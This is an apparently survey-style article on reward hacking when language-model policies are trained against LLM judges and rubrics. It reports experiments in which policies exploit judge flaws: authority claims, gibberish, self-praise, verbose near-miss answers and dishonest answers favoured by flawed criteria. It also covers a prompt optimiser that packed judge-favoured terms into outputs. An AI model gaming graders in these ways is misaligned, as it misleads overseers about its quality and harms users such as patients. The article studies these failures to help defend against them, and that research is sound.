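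The two larger policies and an independent replication provide further evidence for the weak judge. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and again with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Both times the training score rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) fell. The panel used a different prompt from the training judge, so the wording may account for some of the difference. The steady rate under the strong judge rests on only two runs, one per domain, and a third might have drifted upward.

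### Three kinds of false credit

To find out what the judges got wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues gathered all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the judge and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into groups.

One criterion in their data illustrates all three groups of errors. It requires an answer to state that blood plasma grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. A judge accepts part of a compound requirement (36.0% of cases) if it credits an answer that says plasma outgrows the red cells but never mentions dilution. It treats implied content as stated (34.6%) if it credits an answer that says only that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, because the judge has to fill in the mechanism itself. It matches too loosely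 (29.4%) if it credits an answer that says only that blood volume rises in pregnancy, which is on topic but does not make the required claim.

Fan and Yoon give an example from actual judging. A patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer mentions that guidelines differ between regions but contains no questions. The judge still marks the criterion as met.

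The mix of errors hardly changed over training and differed little between the two domains or the two judges. In the earlier worked example, a single trick spread until it filled nearly all the outputs, whereas here the policy seems to have produced more and more near misses of every kind. Under the weak judge, its answers also grew to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science, and a longer answer touches on more topics that a lenient judge can match to a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues take the stable mix as a sign that these are general weaknesses of checking criteria with language models. However, the method may have exaggerated the stability, because GPT-5.4 was told to leave out all medical and scientific content, which makes different errors look more alike.

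The judges were instructed to credit a criterion only if every part of it was met, with an exception for lists of examples. Even so, their most common error was accepting one required element and overlooking another, which accounted for 32.9% of all incorrect credits. The long lists of criteria did not seem to be the main cause. When the researchers had models grade each medical criterion in a separate call, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

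A more direct test is to remove the content that a credit is supposed to depend on. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met one criterion, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, as a control, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content thus lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 points more than deleting general remarks did. The 82% shows how weakly the judge's credit depended on the content, but it is not an error rate for ordinary answers, because these were chosen for having earned credit and some may have lacked the required content to begin with.

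One such credit can reverse what the policy learns from a question. Suppose the judge scores a group of four answers on the chest-pain criteria, with their original weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Two answers urge emergency help and name the causes but use jargon, so each scores 0.85. The other two urge emergency help in plain language but don't name any causes, so each should score 0.65. The group mean is then 0.75, and training discourages the answers that don't name causes. If the judge wrongly credits one of these with naming the causes, its score rises to 1.00 and the mean to 0.8375. That answer is now 0.1625 above the mean, while the two that do name the causes are only 0.0125 above it, so training reinforces it thirteen times as strongly as either of them.

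### A prompt that learned the judge's vocabulary

None of this requires changing the policy's weights. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they left the policy as it was, sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes another method, used in software that reviews commercial contracts. A language model acts as an optimiser, repeatedly rewriting another model's instructions and keeping each new version unless the score drops.

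In some of these tasks, the model decides whether a contract clause breaks a policy, marks the offending text and explains the problem. A judge then checks whether the explanation means the same thing as one written by human reviewers. The judge relied too heavily on certain standard terms. It had failed a correct explanation because an expected phrase was missing, and it could also pass a wrong one because it contained those terms. The optimiser exploited this second error by rewriting the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding defects did not change.

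The numbers come from single runs on models from one company, and the test sets with explanations held at most 19 cases each, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The mechanism is easier to establish than in a training run, because the exploit is written out in the instructions, whereas a shortcut in a model's weights is much harder to find. In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi notes that a shortcut in shared instructions affects a whole class of future answers, but that a team can read it, compare it with earlier versions and remove it.

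Wahi also tried to repair a judge by rewriting its criteria. The judge rated 54 code repositories, and at first its rating exactly matched the reference rating for 25 of them. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps and extra checking steps produced between 23 and 25 matches. A fifth revision kept the criteria but made the judge write its explanation before its score, which raised the number to 28. The gain is small, and human experts supplied only 15 of the reference ratings, while a model supplied the rest. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the judges already gave their explanations first, and the policy still exploited them.

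## Which errors a policy finds, and how soon

Some judges have serious flaws that a policy never exploits. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. To recheck answers that a rule had rejected, they used two versions of one small judge, an off-the-shelf reasoning model and a copy fine-tuned for checking answers. The fine-tuned copy was more accurate on a fixed test set, where it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had missed, against 49% for the original. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began to submit single symbols and long strings of gibberish, which the fine-tuned judge accepted. The training score rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell.

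Nothing like this happened with the original judge, although it had the same kind of flaw. In a separate test, it accepted bare symbols on 24% of problems, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned copy, and gibberish on 21%, compared with 11%. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the flaw.

Flaws in program-based checkers can also go unused. One checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* had a systematic error that was practically unexploitable and only slowed learning. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites that accept some wrong programs, and found that training did not make those programs more common in any of three model families. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI planted 26 kinds of flaw in the checkers for about 750 coding problems. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these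 flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws.

In group-relative training, a policy learns only from answers it has produced, so a flaw in the judge has no effect until the policy happens to write something that triggers it. The judge must then accept such answers often enough for them to outscore the others in their group.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in one number, which anyone with access to the policy and the judge can measure before training:

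exposure = answers per training step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a flawed pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of those answers that the judge accepts as correct. Exposure depends on both, and is the expected number of flawed answers the judge rewards per step at the start of training.

One of their runs had two main candidates. An authority claim, which merely asserts that an advanced method has confirmed the answer, made up 2.13% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepted it on 61% of test problems. An empty explanation, which says that the answer follows from theorems but gives no working, made up 0.59%, and the judge accepted it on 90%. With 256 answers per step, the exposures are

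authority claim: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33

empty explanation: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.36

The policy exploited the authority claim first, from step 60. The authority claim earns more than twice as many rewards per step as the empty explanation, though an audit of the judge alone would rank the empty explanation as the greater danger.

To test the idea more widely, Lyu and colleagues used seven judges and 14 patterns that contain no solution, including bare symbols, random characters, one-word verdicts, instructions addressed to the grader and opening phrases with nothing after them. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes these by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any pattern, so even a judge that accepted all of them would give an exposure below 0.03.

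They therefore raised the propensities on purpose, which they call seeding. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the doses so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This changed a pattern's propensity while its false-positive rate with a given judge stayed the same. Without seeding, the two factors could be hard to separate, for example if judges tend to accept formats that the policy already favours.

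Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four paired four judges with hard and easy questions, nine tested three further judges on hard questions, and three were controls without seeding. Every ten steps, the policy gave 200 answers to test questions. For each pattern, they measured the share of answers that followed it, were wrong and passed the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

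### What exposure predicted

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2, but in 5 it had neither. Lyu and colleagues then seeded two patterns at a time, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. One pattern was more frequent, and the judge was more likely to accept the other. In all six of these runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

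The false-positive rate alone still predicts well whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the first four judges, the exploited pattern has the higher exposure about 97% of the time and the higher false-positive rate about 94% of the time. Exposure is mainly better at predicting which pattern the policy exploits first. Ranking judges with lower overall accuracy as more exploitable gave the right order only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

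Lyu and colleagues' runs included both of Huang and colleagues' judges, the original and the fine-tuned one. On the policy's own answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and a bare opening phrase on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Accuracy tests use ordinary answers, which hardly ever contain these patterns, so fine-tuning can raise a judge's accuracy while making it easier to exploit.

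Exposure also gave a rough forecast of timing. Across the 12 runs, the step at which exploitation began followed

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait before onset. For the authority claim above, the formula gives step 82, but the onset came at step 60. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a pattern takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, although the number ranged from 234 to 804. Before each of the two-pattern runs, they recorded a predicted window for onset, and every onset fell inside its window. But the windows were wide (steps 44 to 153 for the authority claim), and all six onsets came earlier than the central estimate.

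The forecast covers only the first pattern that the policy exploits. Once that pattern fills most of a group, the group's average score approaches the rate at which the judge accepts it, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the more frequent pattern, which the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the worked example above, the policy stopped producing the second pattern, empty explanations, before it could take over.

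### Why only on hard questions

All 12 cases of exploitation involved hard questions, which the original policy answered correctly about 17% of the time, compared with 76% for the easy ones. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard questions but none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets.

The advantage formula accounts for part of the difference, because an accepted answer has a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard questions and 64% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 1.81 on a hard question and 0.70 on an easy one, so a successful exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on a hard question.

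This can't be the whole explanation, because some patterns on easy questions had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not spread. Dividing 9.4 by 2.6 leaves 3.6, which was enough on hard questions. The calculation so far leaves out the times when the judge rejects the pattern and training discourages it. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

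For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this gives (0.61 − 0.21) / 0.41 = 0.98 on hard questions and (0.61 − 0.64) / 0.48 = −0.06 on easy ones. On easy questions, the policy's ordinary answers pass more often than the pattern does, so training slowly removes it. The invented trick in the earlier worked example spread slowly on easier problems for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity, and the resulting score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (99% against 97%).

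Easy questions may offer less protection when the judge gives partial scores. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained a model with 1 billion parameters on short writing tasks and added a hidden reward to the task score for using an unrelated word. The word reached half of the outputs after 38 steps when the task was almost impossible, 77 steps when it was moderately difficult, and 47 steps when the model had full marks from the start. Once every answer had full marks, only the word could make one answer score higher than another. Lyu and colleagues' judges only accept or reject, so an empty trick can at best tie with a correct answer. A judge that adds up weighted criteria is closer to Prime Intellect's case.

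### Blocking one pattern

If exposure determines which pattern comes first, fixing the judge's most obvious flaw may not help. After recording their predictions, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as in the original run, as predicted from exposure.

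In the other two runs, the pattern that had come first was blocked. In one, the pattern with the next-highest exposure took its place, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern never spread, and the policy exploited the pattern that ranked third by exposure. The judge accepted the predicted pattern only 30% of the time, compared with 26% overall, so it had almost no average advantage.

Ranking errors by exposure was correct in three of the four runs, and ranking them by false-positive rate was correct in none, but Lyu and colleagues had chosen runs in which the two rankings disagreed. Blocking the original pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another. Patching flaws one at a time helps little if several have similar exposures.

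### Biases that accompany real answers

The patterns in these runs replace the answer. In open-ended tasks, judges are often biased toward a feature of a genuine answer, such as its tone or layout. Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to study such biases. They tested four features (particular words, warm closing remarks, self-praise and a fixed layout) on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. This gave eight settings, including the self-praise experiment described earlier. In each, one judge gives a clean score and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 when it detects the favoured feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bias in six of the eight settings.

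Wang and colleagues could date the start of exploitation because the environment records the clean score separately. They counted exploitation as having started when the gap between the total and clean scores reached a threshold and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. Some dates are much more precise than others. For the word bias on HealthBench, the combinations gave steps 91 to 95, but for the layout bias they ranged from 301 to 443.

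| Dataset | Favoured feature | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of other answers have the feature, the ratio is (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in the other answers.

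Features with higher ratios generally appeared earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the features they contain. This is plausible because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which would also make it harder for features of weak answers to spread.

The evidence for this account is weak. Only two of the six ratios are above 1, and both are only slightly above it. The word bias on HealthBench gave ratios of 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87 in three runs with bonuses of different sizes, so the small differences among the top four rows may be noise. Self-praise differs more clearly from the rest. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset of the HealthBench word bias from step 133 to step 70.

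Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the self-praise run ended at 36.1, against 47.4 for clean training. With the word and closing-remark biases, the model scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above its starting score of 42.8. Self-praise was also the most harmful bias on an instruction-following benchmark, where it lowered the score to 23.7, against 33.3 for clean training, possibly because self-praise was already associated with weaker answers, so reinforcing it also reinforced their other faults.

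*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found a similar difference between two trigger words. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and still mostly did the arithmetic properly. With the "python" trigger described earlier, it wrote code-like text and made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

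### How the two accounts fit together

Exposure depends on how common a feature is before training, while the odds ratio is a rough guide to how that frequency will change during training. Suppose a feature appears in 1% of answers and is more common in good ones. Ordinary learning might raise it to 3%, tripling its exposure even if the judge's bias had contributed nothing so far.

The odds ratio cannot replace propensity, because it barely reflects how common a feature is. A feature found in 2% of good answers and 1% of the others has a ratio of 2.02, close to the 2.25 above, even though the feature is ten times rarer. Rarity may also explain why the policy did not exploit the bias in two settings, warm closing remarks on VerInstruct and fixed layouts on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that such features are uncommon in those tasks, which means their propensity is low.

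Lyu and colleagues' runs can't test the odds-ratio account, because their detectors exclude any response with a boxed answer or real mathematical work. The patterns they detect therefore almost never accompany a good answer.

A policy's ability to produce a feature also affects how fast that feature spreads after onset. In five of the six settings, the feature became much more common within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout. When directly asked for it, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

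### How far the forecasts carry over

Lyu and colleagues' three unseeded controls showed no exploitation within 300 steps, but the judge may still be exploitable in longer runs or by other policies. If their timing formula held at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would begin only after about 10,000 steps. However, Huang and colleagues' larger policy found its exploits without seeding after about 450 steps.

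The formula may also overstate how much protection rarity gives. In one of Prime Intellect's tests, a rewarded word that appeared in 0.31% of outputs before training appeared in half of them after 45 steps. With 128 outputs per step, its exposure was only 0.4, whereas no pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main runs spread from an exposure below 1.92. Another word was five times as common but spread only 2.5 times as fast, taking 18 steps. If a pattern's frequency grows by a constant factor at each step, the time it takes to spread depends on the logarithm of its starting frequency, so even a very rare pattern may not take long. The comparison with Lyu and colleagues' runs is loose because Prime Intellect used a learning rate a hundred times higher and gave the bonus every time the word appeared.

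Something like deliberate seeding can also happen by accident. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a tiny share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to make models cheat during later reinforcement learning, even models that otherwise resisted it. Lyu and colleagues put that share at about 1%. A team that fine-tunes its policy on another model's answers could therefore unknowingly make the policy more likely to produce such a pattern.

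The training recipe also affects how soon hacking spreads. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on coding problems and found that the initial rate of hacking did not determine when it would reach half of the outputs. The order of the questions, the number of answers per question and the learning rate all affected the timing. Starting with easy questions made hacking reach that level sooner, perhaps because the hard ones were then concentrated late in training, when few correct answers could compete with the exploit. Even with the same recipe, the median onset of five runs differed from that of five others by 24% on average. These results cast more doubt on forecasts of timing than on Lyu and colleagues' rankings, which compare patterns within a single run.

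Propensity may also be harder to measure in larger models that work through a series of tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had commercial models play ten word games in a row, with memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. The models that cheated often started only after several games, and then almost always cheated again, even though their weights never changed. A test on single, fresh games would have missed much of this behaviour.

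## When the criteria leave something out

Suppose an answer to the question about chest pain urges emergency help, names the likely causes and uses plain language, but also suggests taking a relative's leftover heart tablets while waiting for the ambulance. It scores 1.0 under the three criteria from the earlier example. The judge has applied them correctly, but none of them covers harmful advice, so a better judge, or a doctor who only checked the list, would give the same score.

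The exploitation rate can't detect a gap in the criteria, because it compares judges that use the same criteria and the gap affects them all equally. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they kept the judges the same and changed whether the judges saw the criteria.

### The same panel with and without the criteria

The three panel models compared the final answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions, once with each question's criteria and once without. With the criteria, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Leaving out ties, the panel switched from the trained policy's answer to the untrained model's when the criteria were removed on 304 of 432 questions, and switched the other way on only 8.

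In the comparison without criteria, the panel also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

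Each of the three models individually chose the untrained model on 68% to 73% of questions. Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) give examples of such answers in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same starting model on the same medical questions with a different judge. Asked whether allergies can cause a cough, their policy recommended the antihistamine cetirizine four times and signed off three times, starting again each time. A policy trained on science questions correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle, then added a "verification" that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work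 zero. Added passages like these can meet another criterion, and they often don't lower the score if they are false or repetitive.

### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class. The researchers argue that the imbalance is hard to avoid because people can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it can mislead or ramble.

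Each question has about 26 criteria. Suppose 25 of them each require a particular piece of content, one requires that the answer contain no incorrect statements, and all have equal weight. A short, accurate answer that covers seven of the content criteria scores 8/26 = 0.31. A long answer that covers 13 of them but makes five false statements scores 13/26 = 0.50. Tripling the weight of the correctness criterion changes the scores to 10/28 = 0.36 and 13/28 = 0.46, so the long answer still scores higher. A sixth false statement would not lower its score, because it has already failed the only criterion that concerns correctness.

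The trained policy changed as expected from this arithmetic. The weighted share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. When the policy's answers to a question met more presence criteria, they also contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The comparison follows each question across eight checkpoints, so differences in difficulty between questions don't distort it. But any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other, and the experiment did not include a policy trained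 on a more balanced list.

Mahmoud and colleagues also point to HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on correctness and absence, and where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. This comparison doesn't help their case much, because the policy was the same, trained on the same unbalanced criteria, and the judges who rated its quality never saw HealthBench's criteria.

Changing the answers or the scoring rule directly gives better evidence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and reports how each edit changed the training score on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, and adding correct material that no criterion required added 22.7. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A harmless paraphrase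 moved the score by about 1 point, so these last two effects are within the noise. Some of the credit for the additions may be judge error, but the lack of a penalty for the needless test is a gap in the criteria.

Ryu and colleagues varied the scoring rule and trained a new policy on each version. They then had GPT-5.4 compare each policy with the untrained model, using no criteria and the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel.

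| Training score | Criteria met, by weight | Wins against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weighted score | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Precision included | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Precision covers the same two qualities but measures them sentence by sentence, as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The score is then the harmonic mean of precision and coverage (the share of criteria met, by weight):

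score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

An answer with coverage of 0.5 and precision of 0.2 scores 0.29, while one with coverage of 0.4 and precision of 0.6 scores 0.48.

Giving more weight to absence criteria helped less than it should have if the balance of weights were the whole problem. The results better fit a broader explanation, that most faults in an answer don't lower its score. A precision term penalizes every needless or false sentence, including those with faults that nobody thought to list. However, the term rewards two of the qualities that GPT-5.4 was told to look for, so part of the jump to 68.0% comes from that overlap.

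The way the verdicts are combined also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports medical training runs with Qwen3-4B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the model's answers against two sets of HealthBench criteria. Training raised the score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each question, but the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set that physicians had agreed on, which covers, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear. Another run used the same training criteria but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. It ended at 34.9 on the physicians' set, recovering about a third of the loss. Changing the criteria's weights recovered none of it (25.3). Some of the damage that Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to missing criteria may therefore come from adding the criteria up one by one.

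### Does the comparison without criteria have tastes of its own?

The 78.4% figure counts against the trained policy only if the comparison without criteria is the better measure of quality. There is good reason to doubt that it is, because the panel's general instructions favoured brevity, even though it had no list of criteria for each question. Conciseness was one of the five dimensions, with top marks for an answer in which "every sentence earns its place". The instructions also told the panel to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

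Even the rating for factual correctness depends on length, because its scale counts false claims. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If a tenth of claims are false, an answer with 10 claims gets a 5 and one with 30 gets a 3. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, meeting more presence criteria was associated with more false claims but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The policy may have made more claims without a higher error rate.

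Changing the judge's instructions can change which policy wins. *Judging the Judges* includes a judge without criteria that weighs "accuracy, helpfulness, depth, and clarity", and depth tends to favour longer answers. When Ryu and colleagues repeated their comparison with another team's prompt, the win rate of one of their policies rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They did not retest the policy trained on the standard score, so it is unclear whether its 3.1% win rate would hold under that prompt.

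Two judges can also disagree when they follow the same instructions. On science questions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of the pairs it decided, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much more repetitive, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the completeness as worth the extra length.

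There is also evidence that training on criteria improves answers. The losing policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison had improved on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, and experts in Goel and colleagues' experiment mostly preferred the trained model's research plans.

The loss in medicine, however, shows up under measures that depend less on a judge's taste, such as the 28-point fall on the physicians' agreed criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored these criteria, agrees with physicians on them nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure). When a parent wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

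One of those two criteria requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text, so this measure also rewards brevity. But length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When the maximum length was reduced, the policy's answers were 42% shorter and still scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, however, so the test doesn't rule out length as a cause.

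The rise in false claims is the strongest evidence against the trained policy, because a patient may act on any one of them, however many true claims surround it. The overall preference is weaker evidence, because it depends on how a judge weighs completeness against length, and neither experiment had physicians compare the answers. The reversal also did not occur in writing, where both judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* almost always preferred the trained policy.

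### Criteria that a poor answer can satisfy in full

When a language model writes the criteria from the question alone, a poor answer can earn full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks because the criteria check only the capital. An answer that explains convergence wrongly also gets full marks, because the criterion for defining convergence does not include the correct definition.

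The Paris example is purely a gap in the criteria. The convergence example is closer to judge error, since a strict judge might reject a wrong definition even if the criterion didn't give the right one. Yang and colleagues look for such cases by having one model write an answer that meets every criterion and another confirm that it has a serious defect, then repair the criteria before training. Without these repairs, the generated criteria favoured the better of two answers in only 53.7% of a set of reasoning tasks, barely above chance.

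A missing criterion does not by itself reward a flaw. If no criterion checks which continent Paris is in, an answer that places it in Asia scores the same as one that mentions no continent, so training on the score doesn't favour the error. Such a flaw spreads only if it tends to occur with something that earns credit, as when longer answers score higher and also contain more false claims. A mistaken criterion is more dangerous because it rewards the flaw directly.

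*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports mistaken criteria of this kind. Its benchmark has 169 tasks in which the supplied documents cannot support the conclusion the task requires. One task is to give a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents report no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote the criteria for this task, and one item gave full marks for the answer 0.0%, as if missing evidence meant zero probability. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no basis for a figure scored 36.

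Qin and colleagues measured how common this is by having a model read the criteria and write whatever answer would score highest. They tested criteria from 11 models on 150 tasks. A dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the criteria. These rates also depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. When three models judged the same answers to 45 hard tasks, the rates were 33%, 67% and 76%. Criteria based on the benchmark's own answer key never failed on the hard tasks, so the tasks can be scored properly, although the dishonesty check relied on the same key.

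### Choosing the best of five answers

Generated criteria helped somewhat when there was no attacker. For 18 of the hard tasks, Qin and colleagues had a Claude Opus model write the criteria and a Claude Sonnet model write five ordinary answers per task without seeing the criteria. An answer picked at random went beyond the evidence 44.4% of the time, while the highest-scoring answer did so 27.8% of the time, or on 5 of the 18 tasks. On those five tasks, all the answers went beyond the evidence, so no scoring rule could have selected an honest one. On the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. The sample is small, and choosing by score prevented only about three violations compared with choosing at random.

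This result does not carry over to training, because picking one of five answers is a very light form of optimisation. It can make any given answer at most five times as likely, so a trick that appears in 0.1% of a model's answers can appear in at most 0.5% of those selected. Training repeats the selection and also updates the model each time, so small increases compound. If every step made the trick 5% more common, its share would grow from 0.1% to about 13% in 100 steps.

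Best-of-five selection moves a policy at most √(log 5 − 4/5), or about 0.9, from its starting point on Gao and colleagues' distance scale. The improvement Qin and colleagues measured could therefore fall on the early, rising part of a curve like Gao and colleagues'.

A policy in training also differs from both models that Qin and colleagues tested. It doesn't read the criteria, as their attacker did, but it can learn from its scores what earns credit, which the Sonnet model had no chance to do. Qin and colleagues did not test training or selection from larger samples.

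The harm can begin early in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes repeat medical runs that were checked every 50 steps. The score on the physicians' agreed criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 by step 300, so more than half of the drop came in the first sixth of the run.

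## Criteria written by a model that trains alongside the policy

A fixed list of criteria has the same gaps throughout training. Several methods published in 2026 therefore train a rubric generator alongside the policy. EvoLM (Li et al.) is a useful test case because it uses no labels from people or stronger models, so nothing outside the training loop defines "better".

### One round of EvoLM

A single Qwen3-8B model serves as both policy and rubric generator, with a different prompt for each role, and the frozen judge is Qwen3-1.7B. Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy and 50 for the generator until each has had 500 steps.

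In a policy step, the generator writes one list of criteria for each of 64 questions, having seen only the question. The policy writes eight answers to each question. The judge scores from 0 to 1 how fully each answer meets each criterion, then adds up the weighted scores. GRPO then updates the policy as usual, except that the training code discards any group whose eight answers all tie and draws more questions until it has 64 groups with differing scores.

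A generator step compares lists of criteria instead of answers. Each question comes with two of the policy's own answers, one of which counts as better. The generator writes eight candidate lists, the judge scores both answers under every list, and each list earns

reward = 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × format

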